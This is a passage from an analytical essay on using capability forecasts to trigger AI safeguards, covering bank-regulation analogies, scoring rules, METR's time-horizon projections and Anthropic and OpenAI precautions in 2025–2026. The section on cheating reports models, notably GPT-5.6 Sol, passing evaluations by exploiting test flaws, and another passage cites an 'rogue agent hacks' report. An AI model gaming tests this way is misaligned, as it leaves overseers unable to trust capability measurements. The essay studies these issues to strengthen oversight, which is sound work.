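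*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, offers the closest parallel to the three windows. It examines the methods used by 17 large banks. Banks must base their models on at least a year of past data. Using more than the minimum raised the estimated risk by 50 per cent, and the choice of simulation method changed it by at least 10 per cent. Banks with little equity were 30 per cent less likely to make the cautious choices. Outside volatile periods, the lower estimates did not lead to frequent exceptions or penalties. The version accepted for publication (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) adds that banks using a less cautious simulation method had higher actual risk but reported less.

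A general rule such as "use all the data" wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a convenient window, because the longer window was the cautious choice for banks but gives the later date for time horizons.

The same tendency appears in lending as in trading. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that German banks' own estimates of how many borrowers would default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The final version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), reports that banks that gained more from under-reporting did more of it.

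Governments also make forecasts that constrain them, such as forecasts of their own budget balances. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If AI developers behave similarly, the bias would be largest for weight security, which requires forecasting furthest ahead.

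Countries bound by the euro area's limit on deficits made even more optimistic forecasts than the others. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries whose deficits exceeded the limit of 3 per cent of GDP kept forecasting that they would get back below it. This suggests that forecasters can become less honest once a rule depends on their forecasts, which is a worry for forecast triggers. But official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has argued that promoters also make biased forecasts, understating costs to get their projects approved.

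All of this evidence is by analogy. It shows that organisations often bias forecasts downward when a high one would cost them money, but it doesn't show that any AI developer has done so.

### A staff survey at Anthropic

There is little direct evidence about AI developers. The most detailed comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

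The most important question was a short-range forecast of whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. The survey therefore could not have shown whether to start a safeguard with a cutoff of 10 per cent.

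METR also criticised how Anthropic ran the survey. Anthropic began by telling staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with those whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

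In the summary of its original review, published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research.

The review does not show that Anthropic set out to get a low answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. METR found the problems using the survey questions and follow-up details that Anthropic gave it, and expected Anthropic to correct the public report. Perhaps nobody deliberately manipulated the survey, but several small decisions about it all made a low answer more likely, and the company's internal checks didn't catch them.

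### The opposite incentive

Developers can also gain by making a future model sound dangerous. Critics say warnings about future models work as advertising, because a model that might hack into banks sounds impressive. They also say the warnings encourage governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

A company can use warnings about its AI as cheap advertising if they don't commit it to anything. Under a forecast trigger, a company that announces a 40 per cent chance of a dangerous ability also has to build the safeguard, so exaggerating the risk costs money. A company is more likely to abuse the trigger by giving investors one forecast and its safety team another. An auditor could compare the two. Executives who tell investors to expect agents next year that can do a month's work would have trouble defending a safeguard schedule that uses the 196-day doubling time.

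The complaint about rivals is stronger if one forecast binds every company. A leading company that has already built the safeguard loses nothing from an early forecast, while each rival has to spend a year and a lot of money catching up. This would give the leader a reason to exaggerate how soon the capability will arrive. A company's forecast should therefore bind only that company, and a regulator that needs a forecast for the whole field should get it from people who don't work for any of the companies.

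### Fixing the method and taking the earliest forecast

Fixing the method before the pilot runs begin, as in the registered protocols described earlier, is not enough, because past time horizons are public and a developer can work out all three start dates before it commits to a window. An outsider should therefore choose the window, or the developer should have to keep the same one for several years, during which it may stop benefiting the developer.

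A fixed method can also become outdated. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. A protocol tied to the old tasks would have had to change too. The developer could calculate the date with both the old and new tasks, and use the earlier date until an outsider approves the switch. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* similarly forbids banks to rescale past data at their own discretion in a way that shortens the period the model covers.

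Bank regulators also agreed in 2017 that the risk weights from a bank's own model can't fall below 72.5 per cent of those from the regulator's standard method. A similar floor would be easy to add to a forecast trigger. If an agreed default method gave a 20 per cent chance of a crossing and the developer's own method gave 5 per cent, the developer would have to use 14.5 per cent, which would trigger safeguards if the cutoff were 10 per cent. The floor would do little good if the default method's forecast was itself too low.

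Another option is to calculate several forecasts and act on the earliest. In the three-window example, the developer would start work immediately instead of in nine months. Suppose, as before, that the safeguard costs 1 a month and avoids a loss of 10 a month after a crossing. The extra nine months of protection cost 9 and are unnecessary if the slowest trend is right, but they avoid a loss of 90 if the fastest is right. If those are the only two possibilities, starting immediately is worthwhile as long as the fastest trend has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right.

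The drawback is that adding forecasts can only make the date earlier. If ten independent forecasters each raise a false alarm for 20 per cent of harmless models, at least one will do so for 89 per cent. A single forecaster who exaggerates, perhaps to hurt a rival, can also set the date. The protocol should therefore list the forecasts in advance and keep the list short. Acting on the second-earliest of five forecasts would prevent any one forecaster from triggering the safeguard alone, while still leaning towards caution.

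### Audits and independent panels

Besides checking the developer's arithmetic, an auditor can ask for the start date under every reasonable combination of the seven choices and see where the developer's date falls. If most combinations give a start date that has already passed and the developer's is nine months away, the developer should have to explain why, even if it can defend each choice separately.

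The METR review shows that an audit can find problems of this kind. But it took 52 days from the official start until METR gave Anthropic the finished versions, which is too slow for a forecast that has to change within weeks. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not do so or remove anything from the text, but a developer with more to hide might use a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Audits are also not guaranteed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so, as thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

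Chile has gone further by giving independent experts the judgements a government would be most tempted to skew. Since 2000, expert panels have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit the government can blame on the business cycle. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. This is only one country, but the same division of work would suit AI developers. An outside panel could set the doubling time and the width of the interval, and the developer could supply the information only it has, such as its planned compute and pilot results.

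### The Basel traffic light

Bank regulators also penalise banks whose models are wrong too often. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test that counts a bank's exceptions over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should have about 2.5. Regulators multiply a bank's capital requirement by a larger number when it has more exceptions.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
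|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the regulator can also forbid the bank to use its model. The amber zone exists because luck can make an accurate model look bad. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11 per cent of such periods. A model whose losses exceed VaR three times as often as they should has fewer than seven exceptions in 37.5 per cent of them. The Committee admitted that no single limit would catch most bad models without also penalising good ones, but it preferred an imperfect rule to judgement alone.

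The banks that Begley and colleagues studied were already subject to this test, so it did not stop under-reporting. One reason is that a bank that under-reports can hold less capital now and faces the penalty later, if at all. By then it may have recovered and may be able to raise capital more cheaply. An AI developer has a similar incentive if delaying a safeguard lets it release a product now and the penalty comes a year later.

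AI developers also have far fewer results to count. A company that releases three or four major models a year would need decades to collect 250 forecasts of crossings. It could instead forecast many benchmark scores for each model. Suppose it gives upper limits for 40 scores, each meant to hold 95 per cent of the time, and a regulator flags any model that exceeds five or more of them. If the errors are independent, the regulator would flag about 5 per cent of an honest developer's models. It would miss about 26 per cent of the models from a developer whose limits fail three times as often as they should. In practice the errors are not independent, because one surprisingly strong model can exceed many limits at once. A regulator should therefore look for failures across several models before it assumes bad faith.

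After one model with five or more failures, the developer could be required to start its next safeguard three months earlier than its own forecast suggests. After two such models in a row, it could be required to use the outside panel's forecast instead of its own. Neither step depends on proving that the developer meant to mislead anyone. Both take effect before the next training run, when the developer would otherwise benefit from another low forecast.

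## Checking forecasts against what the models turned out to do

Someone has to score a developer's forecasts before a regulator can penalise it for poor ones. But the developer may have made only five forecasts about a dangerous capability, with only one case of a model reaching the capability threshold to check them against, and testers may disagree about whether the model reached it.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

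Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gave for a crossing, and let $o$ be 1 if the model crossed and 0 if it did not. The Brier score for that forecast is $(p-o)^2$. Summing over both outcomes, as researchers do over the options on multiple-choice tests, would double it. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the model crossed and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not. Lower is better for both scores.

Under both rules, forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. If that probability is $q$, the Brier score they should expect is

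$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the forecast, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe. This would not be true under a rule that used the gap between $p$ and $o$ without squaring it. A forecaster who believed the probability was 15 per cent would expect a gap of 0.255 after reporting 15 per cent and 0.15 after reporting zero. Under that rule, a developer would do best to report zero for every crossing it thought less likely than not, so no safeguard with a cutoff below 50 per cent would start until the developer thought a crossing more likely than not.

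However, scoring gives developers little reason to be honest near a cutoff. A developer that believes 12 per cent but reports 9, to stay below a 10 per cent cutoff, worsens its expected Brier score by only $(0.12-0.09)^2 = 0.0009$. A penalty that small is unlikely to persuade it to pay for a secure data centre, so scoring can't replace outside checks on how the developer arrived at its number.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model crosses the capability threshold after a forecast of 5 per cent, the Brier score is 0.90 and the logarithmic score is 3.0. After a forecast of 0.1 per cent, they are 1.00 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for safeguards with very low cutoffs, where work would start at a forecast of 5 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent. However, one bad miss can outweigh dozens of good forecasts in the logarithmic score,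 and a crossing after a forecast of zero makes it infinite.

### Calibration and coverage

Forecasters are calibrated if about one in ten of the events they put at 10 per cent happen, and likewise for other probabilities. If 10 of 100 models cross the capability threshold, a forecaster who says 10 per cent for every model is calibrated but can't tell the developer which models need a safeguard. Another forecaster might say 40 per cent for 20 of the models, of which 8 cross, and 2.5 per cent for the other 80, of which 2 cross. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score (0.0675 rather than 0.09), and a developer who applies the safeguard at 10 per cent or above could leave it off 80 models.

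For numerical forecasts, such as benchmark scores, the equivalent check is coverage, meaning that about nine in ten results should fall inside a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals. Since anyone can pass this check with very wide intervals, a common scoring rule, where lower is better, takes the interval's width and adds 20 for each point the result falls outside it. If a model scores 65, an interval of 40 to 60 gets $20 + 20 \times 5 = 120$, while an interval of 30 to 70 gets 40. A scorer should also count results above and below the interval separately, because safeguards come too late when results are above it.

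### One crossing in five runs

Suppose that a developer completes five large training runs and one of the models crosses a threshold. One forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance every time and another gave 30 per cent. Their Brier scores are the same:

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2}{5} = \frac{0.7^2 + 4 \times 0.3^2}{5} = 0.17.$$

But if the safeguard has a 20 per cent cutoff, the lower forecast never triggers it and the higher one always does.

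Comparing costs doesn't help either. A 20 per cent cutoff implies that a safeguard costing 1 avoids a loss of 5. One of the five runs crossed, so never acting loses 5, and acting on every run also costs 5. The totals are equal because the share of runs that crossed happens to equal the cutoff.

The forecaster who said 30 per cent has a slightly better logarithmic score, 0.526 against 0.545, but as evidence this amounts to odds of only 1.1 to 1. A sixth run would break the tie in the Brier scores, putting that forecaster ahead by 0.22 against 0.28 if the model crossed the threshold, and the one who said 10 per cent ahead by 0.14 against 0.16 if it didn't. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster would typically take 20 to 26 runs, or five to nine years for a company that trains three or four major models a year.

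A single crossing can still discredit an extremely low forecast. If the developer had correctly forecast a 1 per cent chance of crossing for each of five independent runs, the chance of any crossing would have been only 5 per cent. With forecasts of 0.1 per cent, it would have been 0.5 per cent. Five runs without a crossing are much less informative, because this would happen 59 per cent of the time even if every model had a 10 per cent chance of crossing.

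### Scoring benchmark forecasts as well

A developer can learn more from the same five runs by forecasting each model's score as well as whether it will reach the threshold. Under the sample clause, the developer could forecast how many of the 40 networks each model will take over. If the forecasts for three successive models are 14, 15 and 15 and the results are 18, 19 and 19, the forecasts are clearly too low, even though no model has reached the threshold of 20.

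The developer could also forecast 40 benchmark scores for each model. Five runs would then give 200 results, but these would not be independent. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 scores provide about as much information as $40/(1 + 39 \times 0.3) \approx 3$ independent ones. Five runs would then provide the equivalent of about 16 independent results, three times as many as the threshold forecasts alone.

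The scorer should report forecasts of general abilities separately from forecasts of dangerous ones. A developer might predict general knowledge to within a point but be badly wrong about hacking, and an average over 200 benchmarks would hide the error. The benchmarks closest to the dangerous ability should get the most attention. Outside panels have already made public forecasts on such questions, and some were far off.

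### METR's forecast for OpenAI

One published forecast is specific enough to check. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR thought that the agents OpenAI might develop over the next six months were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to get and defend the resources they would need to operate independently of people. This forecast assumed that the trend in time horizons would continue without a break.

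METR based this partly on a deliberately aggressive projection. It resampled its test data many times, each time getting a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models. It extended each of these trends into the future, starting 60 days before the model's release in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally. It then took the value that 97.5 per cent of the projections stayed below, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger.

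METR later measured several models from the period, counting any attempt in which the model cheated as a failure.

| Model | Developer | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
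| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | None published |

METR's projection held for the three OpenAI models it measured, all of which reached half the upper value of 13 hours 25 minutes or less. Mythos Preview seems to have exceeded that value, but METR had projected only OpenAI's models. As a limit for the whole industry, the value would have been wrong within six months.

This success is weak evidence that the method is well calibrated. A method whose upper values hold only 80 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 97.5, would still pass a single test four times in five. One relevant result is also missing, because METR has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts its measurements, warns against treating them as a complete record. The measurements are also imprecise. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai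 News* (Dan, 2026) reports a 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2 of 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, so its true horizon may have been above the limit.

The original tasks could hardly have shown that the forecast was wrong. METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched, on each task, the best agent it had ever tested on that task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours on the full set, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some tasks that METR considered faulty. A real model would have had to outperform this hypothetical agent to pass 13 hours 25 minutes on the full set.

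### Two changes to the measurements

In January 2026, METR replaced some of these tasks and added others. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes on the new set, 46 per cent higher than before, although the model had not changed. If the upper value rose by the same percentage, it would be 19.6 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11 per cent, and an equal rise would put the upper value at about 15 hours. Comparing new measurements with the old upper value is therefore probably too strict on METR, and it isn't clear that Mythos Preview would have exceeded an adjusted one.

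METR published its figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex before its March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, and its figure for GPT-5.4 afterwards. This difference in timing may explain some of the apparent decline from 6.6 to 5.7 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other choices also change the estimated horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Marking every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowers it from 12 hours to 9, even though the model is then credited with more successes. This is because, without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve falls more steeply and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

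Comparing the results with the central trend is more informative than checking whether the upper value held. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of almost 4 hours on the new tasks. If OpenAI's horizon doubled every 131 days, a model released on 5 March 2026 should have reached about 7 hours, or 5.5 if the correction took the full 20 per cent off the starting value. GPT-5.4 came out that day with 5.7 hours, so OpenAI's models kept roughly to the trend. This check relies on hindsight, though, because METR did not publish the 131-day figure until January.

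### When cheating decides the result

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR found 14 such cases in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and marked them as failures. This choice had a modest effect on the model's measured performance, but it matters much more for later models.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
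| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (old tasks) | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | Over 23 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from a news report by Smith that is marked as AI-generated, so they warrant some caution. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports that discarding the suspect attempts gave a third estimate, 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

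METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, after the forecast period. But METR's allowance for internal use would suggest that OpenAI had the model 60 days earlier, in late April. If so, the forecast either held or failed by a factor of 20, depending on how one treats cheating. A developer should therefore decide how to count cheating before training. For a hacking threshold, it may be wrong to count all cheating as failure, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the ability that the threshold describes.

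### Outcomes that nobody observes

A pause in training can keep testers from finding out whether a forecast was right. Leaving such cases out would distort the record, because the forecasts that lead to a pause are the highest ones. Under the sample clause, a forecast of 40 per cent stops training at half the planned compute until the secure storage works. The developer could make one forecast for the halfway point and another for the complete run. A tester could then check the first during the pause and the second if training resumes. Misuse filters are less of a problem, because a tester can use a version of the model without them. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently for this reason.

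Weak elicitation can make a low forecast look right. If one model in ten crosses the threshold but the test detects only 60 per cent of crossings, a developer that always forecasts 6 per cent will appear perfectly calibrated. The choice of tools alone can make a test miss a crossing. In a preliminary comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex tools, against 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's, though the tasks were not quite the same. A scorer should treat "no crossing" as provisional and ask for a second test some months later, when testers know the model better.

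Developers also change their plans, and a forecast for one amount of compute gives little information about a model trained with twice as much. If the developer has registered its forecasting formula, a scorer can enter the compute actually used and see what the method would have predicted. The original forecast should stay on record, because the developer chose its safeguards based on it.

Forecasters can also define their subject so that some outcomes can't prove them wrong. Before the November evaluation, METR asked whether "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 would be dangerous, and defined the term as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A larger gain would not have counted against that forecast. METR has since recommended defining forecasts by inputs such as time or compute to avoid this circularity.

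The November projection still excluded breaks in the trend, and METR gave no probability for a break. A forecast used as a trigger needs to account for them. If, for example, a break has a 10 per cent chance, and half of all breaks would take a model past the projection's upper value, the total chance of passing that value is $0.9 \times 0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 7 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if breaks are excluded.

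### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't score a forecast that stays private, and OpenAI's 2023 plan to register predictions has so far given them little to score. A developer that publishes only some of its forecasts can also leave out the inaccurate ones, so it should list every planned run beforehand and account for each one afterwards.

| What to publish | When | What an outsider can do with it |
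|---|---|---|
| The threshold, the test and the rule on cheating | Before training | Decide whether a crossing happened |
| The probability of a crossing, with a central forecast and interval for the test score | Before training | Score the forecast even if there is no crossing |
| Planned compute, data and post-training, or a hash of the details | Before training | See whether the plan changed |
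| Results for each task, the tools used and the testers' time | After the test | Recalculate the outcome if the method changes |
| The fate of every planned run, including cancelled ones | Once a year | Find missing forecasts |

METR already does part of this by publishing its analysis code and raw data. But its 20-hour limit depended partly on confidential information from OpenAI, and it didn't independently verify OpenAI's assurances about the model. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on private information. A developer should give up the right to block publication of a registered forecast's outcome.

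Existing standards could help with reporting the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions STREAM, which lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and AEF-1, which covers the independence and access of outside evaluators. Someone would have to write a similar standard for the forecast itself.

### What a bad score should change

A bad score is most directly useful for correcting the next forecast. If a model crosses the capability threshold after the sample clause's forecast of 9 per cent, the record becomes two misses in 21, and the rule of succession gives $3/23$, or 13 per cent. The next model would then require secure storage if it had the same predicted score. Penalties can wait until there are more results.

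The developer should also find out which part of the forecast failed. The forecast may have started from a score that was too low, assumed growth that was too slow, or left out a new training method. Adding the miss to the backtests widens the next forecast's interval but doesn't correct any of these errors. If benchmark scores repeatedly exceed their forecast intervals, the developer should stop using the method to trigger safeguards with long lead times, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

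A developer should change less in response to a good score than to a bad one. Five correct forecasts of "no crossing" are weak evidence that its forecasts are reliable, and if it narrows its intervals because of them, its safeguards could come too late for the sixth model. Before it relaxes anything, it should have a long run of benchmark forecasts that were neither too low nor too wide, on tests hard enough for the newest models to fail.

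## Cases in which developers acted before a crossing was shown

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards several times without a test showing that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. Usually the model already existed and its test results were inconclusive. A few decisions concerned models not yet trained, and these are better evidence of whether developers will act on a forecast.

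### Biological weapons in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and that it was already preparing them. It did not quantify that probability. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4.

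The February statement was a forecast about a later model, but in May Anthropic acted because it was unsure whether Opus 4, a model it already had, had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy also limited its choice, because it had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. Anthropic kept the safeguards for its later top models, so if Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company had only built them early.

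In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach its High level in biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing. It did not name a model, a date or a probability. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the test for that level.

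The June forecast seems to have come true within about a month, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had. A developer that predicts a High model and then applies the High label as a precaution will always appear to have predicted correctly. The survey question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating during 2025 has the same problem. Respondents were forecasting a company's decision rather than a crossing, though the decision is easier to observe.

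Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of that year had crossed the threshold. Language models did not measurably help the novices in the trial, though too few people finished the tasks to settle the question. If these were false alarms, the main downside was filters on a narrow range of biological and chemical topics, and both companies still released their products.

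### Hacking, from December 2025 to September 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen steeply in the preceding months, and it expected them to keep rising. This forecast changed how OpenAI prepared for later models. Because the assumption covered every new model, OpenAI no longer needed a separate forecast for each one. In cost-loss terms, it treated the probability of reaching High as above its cutoff for every new model, without stating the probability or the cutoff.

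On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, its first launch at that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence of a crossing, so it was acting on doubt about an existing model rather than a forecast. The December assumption probably helped, because staff who expect a High model can build monitoring and access controls before the final tests.

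On 7 August, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. This is the clearest case of a precaution that later evidence supported. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, the paused work could have continued under weaker security for another 25 days.

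OpenAI could pause work immediately, but it could not finish the new security measures as quickly. If it had started planning for a Critical model when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had six months, which is the time the SL5 task force allows a fully prepared laboratory to make the final switch.

### A training run moved to January

Some pauses in 2026 came after something had gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes one. In late November, Anthropic disclosed a delay that it said had a different cause.

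Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that pre-training was moved from November to January.

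This six-week delay before pre-training came earlier in a model's life than any of the other decisions. Delaying at that stage avoids leaving a finished model exposed while the developer tests it and before it is secured. Six weeks is too short to build high-end security from scratch, but it may be enough to finish measures already well advanced. Freedom Bunker (2026), summarising the essay, reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and had set up locked-down computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

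The delay is best classed as general caution about a later model. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had argued that developers should slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November he added that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Neither these warnings nor the accounts of the delay give a probability that the next Claude will cross a particular threshold.

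Anthropic did have more specific forecasts. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October inside the company, and thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics". Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, when it filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It therefore had these forecasts at about the time it postponed a model, but none of these accounts connects the two, and the forecasts may concern a different model.

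Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The prospectus had already described a deliberate delay of more than a month to protect the weights, which is evidence against others' suggestion that Anthropic had missed its schedule and called this restraint. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by giving an auditor its planned start date before changing it.

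Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic kept releasing other models during the autumn, so the delay cost it little in immediate sales.

### A waiting period that needs no forecast

Anthropic also promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Like a compute limit, the wait does not require anyone to predict a dangerous ability, and staff can use the time to study the model before using it to help build the next one.

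In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself, so 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days, and six waits of 90 days would add about 18 months. That would be enough time for many safeguards, but less than preparing for SL5 requires.

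According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and does not commit the company to them permanently. He would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept pace. A regulator would have to predict a model's capabilities to block a training run before it starts. Amodei's essay does not propose specific thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

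### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR used its visit to estimate how quickly these thresholds may be approaching. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on about 15 interviews and internal data, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

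A change of this size affects when a developer must start work on a safeguard. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the slope Anthropic fitted in the spring, and a threshold is 20 points away, a model would cross it in about 18 months. A developer whose safeguard takes nine months to put in place could then wait almost nine months before starting. At 1.9 times that rate, the crossing is about nine months away and the developer has to start now. METR's interval gives a range of 6 to 12 months until the crossing.

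Outsiders could not see part of the acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Someone who extended the trend through public releases would have predicted too late a date for a crossing. But thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so insiders' access does not fully explain the low forecasts.

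Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison.

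METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

### Whether a threshold has already been crossed

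Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further than the report's main findings. She wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that based on the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. The policy sets that threshold at AI doubling the 2018–2024 pace of progress.

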